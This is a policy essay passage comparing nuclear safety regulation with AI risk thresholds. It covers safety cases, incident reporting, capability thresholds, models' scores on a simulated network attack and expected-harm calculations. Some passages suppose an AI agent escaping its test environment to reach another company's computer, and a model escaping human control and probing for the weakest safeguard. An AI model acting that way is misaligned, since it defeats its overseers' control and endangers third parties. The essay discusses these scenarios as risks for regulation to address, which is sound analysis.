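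In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (September 2026), Jackson, Raman and colleagues reported on a workshop with 22 experts. They took inspiration from the Reactor Safety Study but thought its methods had limited use for AI, because analysts can't list and bound the ways a general-purpose model might fail. The EU's code of practice calls for "state of the art" risk modelling from AI companies, but they found no consensus on what that is.

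The British safety case has also spread to AI. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) dates its formal introduction for British nuclear plants to 1965. A safety case is meant to cover a system from early design to closure, but most AI versions concentrate on the decision to release a finished model. The paper compares this with aircraft, which are safe because of engineering decisions made throughout their development, not merely because they don't crash in tests. The criticism is fair, since a company that first looks for dangerous abilities after training has missed the easiest time to prevent them.

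### Objections to the analogy

Some critics accept the nuclear precedent but think AI companies misuse it. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) draw on Chauncey Starr's view that experts in a democracy should measure risks and let others decide which to accept. They argue that AI companies have taken over both jobs. They also criticize Google DeepMind for using safety cases to set targets. They say a safety case should show that a system meets a target someone else has set.

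The paper's point about who decides is strong, but it is a little generous in describing American safety thresholds as the product of broad democratic deliberation. The NRC held workshops and invited comments, but five appointed commissioners chose the 0.1 percent figure, and one of them called it arbitrary. The core damage benchmark received even less public comment.

Another objection is that AI differs too much from nuclear technology. In *Catastrophic Liability*, Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) acknowledge that nuclear weapons are a poor comparison because they are centrally controlled and have clear physical limits, but argue that civilian power plants are closer to AI because they are useful and can fail disastrously. However, the rules they borrow concern liability and documentation, which depend much less on being able to calculate risk.

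Some people think nuclear regulation is too strict to imitate. Fingleton's examples from Britain support this view of the rules on small radiation doses in normal operation. They provide less evidence about the rules on severe accidents, which are the better comparison for the dangers that AI companies' thresholds address.

### End states, components and the pace of change

By 1986 nuclear engineers could use core damage as the physical end state in their calculations, because nearly every serious accident at a water-cooled reactor involves it. For AI, state laws and company policies define the final harm. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act cover risks of contributing to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. But AI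 has no equivalent of core damage. A biological attack, a power grid failure and a model that escapes human control have no physical stage in common, so a regulator would need a different intermediate target for each.

Rasmussen's team could calculate how often a cooling system would fail because it had data on pumps and valves. Neural networks, the basis of modern AI models, do not divide neatly into parts with known failure rates. Wisakanto and her colleagues add that a model may fail in new ways, and that developers can change its behaviour through further training. Analysts therefore often rely on expert judgment. Touzet's team describes one method in which researchers show cybersecurity experts the hardest tasks a model can do, then ask how likely an attacker with that model would be to complete one step of an attack. This method is more careful than the AEC's 1957 poll of experts, but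 its estimates are still based on opinion.

Reactors also change slowly. The Reactor Safety Study took three years, and the plants it described were still running when it ended. AI models can improve greatly in that time. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) collected results from a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, mostly from tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute.

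| Model | Release | Average steps completed | Complete attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | August 2024 | 1.7 | 0 of 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 11 | 0 of 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 16 | 0 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 22 | 2 of 10 |
| Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 22 | 6 of 10 |

The comparison exaggerates the change somewhat, because GPT-4o could process only a tenth as much text per attempt as the others. Models got up to 59 percent further when testers raised that limit tenfold, and the gains showed no sign of levelling off. Results therefore depend on the computing budget as well as the model, and an attacker may have a larger budget than the tester. In an earlier report, Mythos Preview completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts instead of 6.

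### Incidents as precursors

The NRC's precursor programme relies on reports of equipment failures and unplanned shutdowns that American plant owners have to submit. The EU's AI Act similarly requires companies with the largest models to report serious incidents.

Ortega (2025), in *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, proposed that the United States require AI companies to report incidents, including near misses, under rules partly modelled on the NRC's. Before releasing a model to the public, a company would write an argument that the model did not threaten national security. It would then have to report within 24 hours any event that weakened this argument. For example, if the company had claimed that its model could not help a non-expert find and exploit a software flaw, a single case of the model doing so would count as an incident, even if nobody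 suffered a loss. A government agency could investigate and order changes at every relevant company.

The main strength of this definition is that a company would not have to wait for harm before reporting an event. However, a company that claims little would have little to report, so the agency would need to set a minimum list of claims. Ortega also limited the proposal to models already available to the public. Kierans and her colleagues note that companies may use their most advanced models internally for long periods before releasing them, so some of the most informative events could happen before the reporting duty applied.

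Even complete reporting would not produce figures like the NRC's. An AI agent (a model that carries out tasks by itself) might, for example, escape its test environment and reach another company's computer. To rate this event as a precursor, an analyst would need to know the probability that it would lead to a catastrophe if the remaining safeguards were tested. The NRC can calculate a similar probability for a loss of grid power because it has a risk model of each plant. There is no accepted model of this kind for AI agents.

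Incident reports would still be useful without these probabilities. They could show which safeguards fail most often, whether one fault defeats several of them, and whether companies correct the cause. An agency would also learn about routes to harm that the risk models had left out.

### Consequences, access and malice

A reactor contains a known amount of radioactive material, which roughly limits the harm an accident can cause. Ortega cites the Reactor Safety Study's worst case of about 3,000 early deaths and many later cancers. The worst cases researchers discuss for AI include engineered pandemics and the loss of human control, and some of these cases could kill everyone.

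This makes expected harm hard to use as a target. Suppose that each year a model had a 1 in 10 chance of contributing to an attack that killed 1,000 people and a 1 in a million chance of contributing to human extinction. The first risk amounts to 100 expected deaths a year and the second to 8,000. Nearly all of the total comes from the extinction risk, whose probability is the hardest to check. If that probability were ten times higher or lower, the total would change almost tenfold. A separate limit on the largest disasters, like Britain's for accidents that kill 100 or more people, would at least keep them from being hidden in a single average.

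In 1986 the NRC also had the legal power to inspect plants, demand records, order changes and withdraw a licence. AI companies often rely on private tests that outsiders can't easily repeat. Government institutes and other outside groups test some models, but Anterola's team found in July 2026 that no existing law enforced a common minimum threshold across companies. SB 53, for example, penalises a developer for breaking its own safety framework, but not for having a weak one. A company with a high threshold could therefore comply more easily than one with a low threshold.

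The most important difference between nuclear and AI risks may be their causes. If an AI regulator excluded deliberate harm from its goals, as the NRC excluded sabotage in 1986, it would leave out most cyberattacks and biological attacks, which are two of the three dangers that the leading companies track. The third, AI that automates AI research, could make other dangers worse. Unlike a faulty valve, a model that escaped human control might also look for the weakest safeguard, as a saboteur would.

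Past attack rates are a less reliable guide to the future than the failure rates of equipment such as pumps, because attackers can change their methods once they learn which ones a model blocks. Liability is one way regulators can deal with this. Kierans and her colleagues point out that nuclear operators remain liable for harm by third parties if the operators' security was inadequate, and suggest a similar principle for AI companies. This would give companies a reason to improve their safeguards even if nobody could estimate the number of attackers.

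### Capability thresholds as surrogates

Core damage frequency (CDF) can stand in for a health objective because analysts can estimate how likely a core damage accident is to kill someone nearby. A capability threshold needs a similar link to harm, but it is further from harm than CDF because it describes what a model can do rather than how often something goes wrong. In this respect it resembles the amount of radioactive material in a reactor. Touzet and colleagues call capability scores inputs to a risk model rather than its output.

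The missing step is to estimate how much extra harm to expect if a model with a given ability becomes available under given conditions. For cyberattacks, this depends on the number of extra attempts, the chance that each succeeds and the damage from a success. Suppose public access to a model leads to 200 extra attempts a year on important targets, 1 in 100 attempts succeeds, and 1 in 50 successes causes more than $1 billion in damage. The model would then add one such attack every 25 years on average (200 × 0.01 × 0.02 = 0.04 a year). If each input could be three times too high or too low, the estimate ranges from about one attack a year to one in 675 years.

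Anterola and colleagues made a more detailed calculation of this kind, using their own estimates for most inputs. They started from cybercrime damage of about $500 billion a year worldwide without AI, and considered a model as capable as Mythos Preview. To keep the added harm below $1 billion a year, a company would have to reduce attackers' effective access to about 1.5 percent of what the public would have, which implies that full public access would add about $67 billion a year. Their result is proportional to the starting damage figure, so the table also shows the low and high ends of their range for that figure.

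| Yearly damage without AI | Added by public access | Access that would keep added harm below $1 billion |
|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | $13 billion | 7.5% |
| $500 billion | $67 billion | 1.5% |
| $1 trillion | $133 billion | 0.75% |

On these assumptions, the risk from public access is far above the limit in every row. Whether restricted access is safe enough depends on which row is right and on how well a company checks its customers and guards against stolen accounts, which outsiders can't yet audit. The comparison with $1 billion is also rough, because the laws apply that figure to a single incident and the calculation covers a whole year.

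The calculation shows why a capability threshold alone is a weak surrogate. The same model could cause very different amounts of harm depending on whether its developer kept it inside the company, sold access to the public, or published the files that let anyone run and modify it. The NRC's LERF limit has a milder version of this problem, because it is the same at every site even though roads and populations differ. A better AI surrogate would specify a capability level, a type of access, and a tested set of safeguards.

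Anterola's team also proposed a common cyber threshold that does not depend on the dollar estimate. A company would have to strengthen its safeguards once a model's rate of completing the whole simulated attack was distinguishable from zero, meaning that the lower end of a statistical confidence interval was above zero. This test was meant to keep one lucky run from triggering the requirement, but it does not, because a single success always puts the lower end of the interval they chose above zero.

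The number of attempts matters more. A model that succeeds 5 percent of the time has a 40 percent chance of crossing the threshold in 10 attempts and a 92 percent chance in 50. A company that wanted to stay below the threshold would prefer 10 attempts. The proposal requires testers to fix the number in advance, but someone other than the company should choose it.

This threshold resembles the NRC's core damage benchmark, which came from a judgement that core melts should be rare, not from the health objectives. The threshold may still be a sensible trigger for caution, but a company that stays below it has not shown that the risk is acceptable. For biological weapons, the team found too little evidence to propose a number.

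AI companies' risk thresholds are often not clearly linked to a specific level of harm. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave OpenAI a score of 16 percent for setting a risk tolerance, partly because its capability thresholds were not explicitly linked to its own definition of severe harm. Google DeepMind's cyber threshold refers to "additional expected harm at severe scale" but doesn't give an amount. Anthropic has no threshold for cyberattacks. It wrote in an earlier version of its policy that the right level was not yet clear, and it dropped the category in the February 2026 version, though it still tests for the ability to carry out such attacks.

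Many AI companies assess marginal risk, the risk a model adds to a baseline, but *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) criticises them for using inconsistent baselines. The NRC's health objectives also limit added risk, but they compare a plant's risk with the risk of accidents and cancers from other causes, so building more reactors does not loosen the limit. If an AI company compares each new model with those already available, the baseline rises with every release. Each release might look harmless if it added only 1 percent to the risk, but seventy such releases would double it.

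### Whether to set a number now

The case against setting a numerical risk target for AI now is that it could reassure people without reducing the risk, as TEPCO's very low core damage frequency estimates did before the Fukushima accident. An AI company might calculate a one-in-a-million yearly chance that its model causes a catastrophe, but miss the most likely cause. Outsiders could not easily detect the omission, and the company could use its precise figure to resist further safeguards.

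Supporters can answer that the nuclear goals also came before anyone could check them. The NRC adopted its trial goals only four years after it disowned the Reactor Safety Study's estimate of overall risk, and most plant owners had completed a PRA by 1995. Even the failed attempt to define a large release showed how much the health objectives allowed. Three Mile Island had already given the NRC a strong reason to improve its methods, so the goals do not deserve all the credit, but they did give analysts specific questions to answer. In Anterola's work on biological weapons, trying to derive a number similarly showed which evidence was missing.

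AI companies also accept some risk whenever they release a model, whether or not they state how much. Koessler and her co-authors therefore argue that the difficulty of choosing a limit is a reason to start early. Their argument is persuasive if the limit is used for learning and comparison, but much less so if it is used to decide whether a model may be released. The nuclear goals were added to licensing, inspections and required containments, which remained in place even if the risk estimates were wrong. An AI limit would not be backed by an equally developed set of rules.

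The NRC's two-year trial of its safety goals, which began in 1983, is a better precedent than its final policy. The agency kept the goals out of licensing and tested them on decisions it had already made. An AI regulator could ask several independent teams to estimate the risk from past releases and publish their ranges and assumptions. If the teams' answers differed by a factor of 1,000, the regulator should not use a risk limit to approve a release, but it would know which disagreements to study first. Until the estimates improved, it could add safeguards because of a high estimate but not remove them because of a low one.
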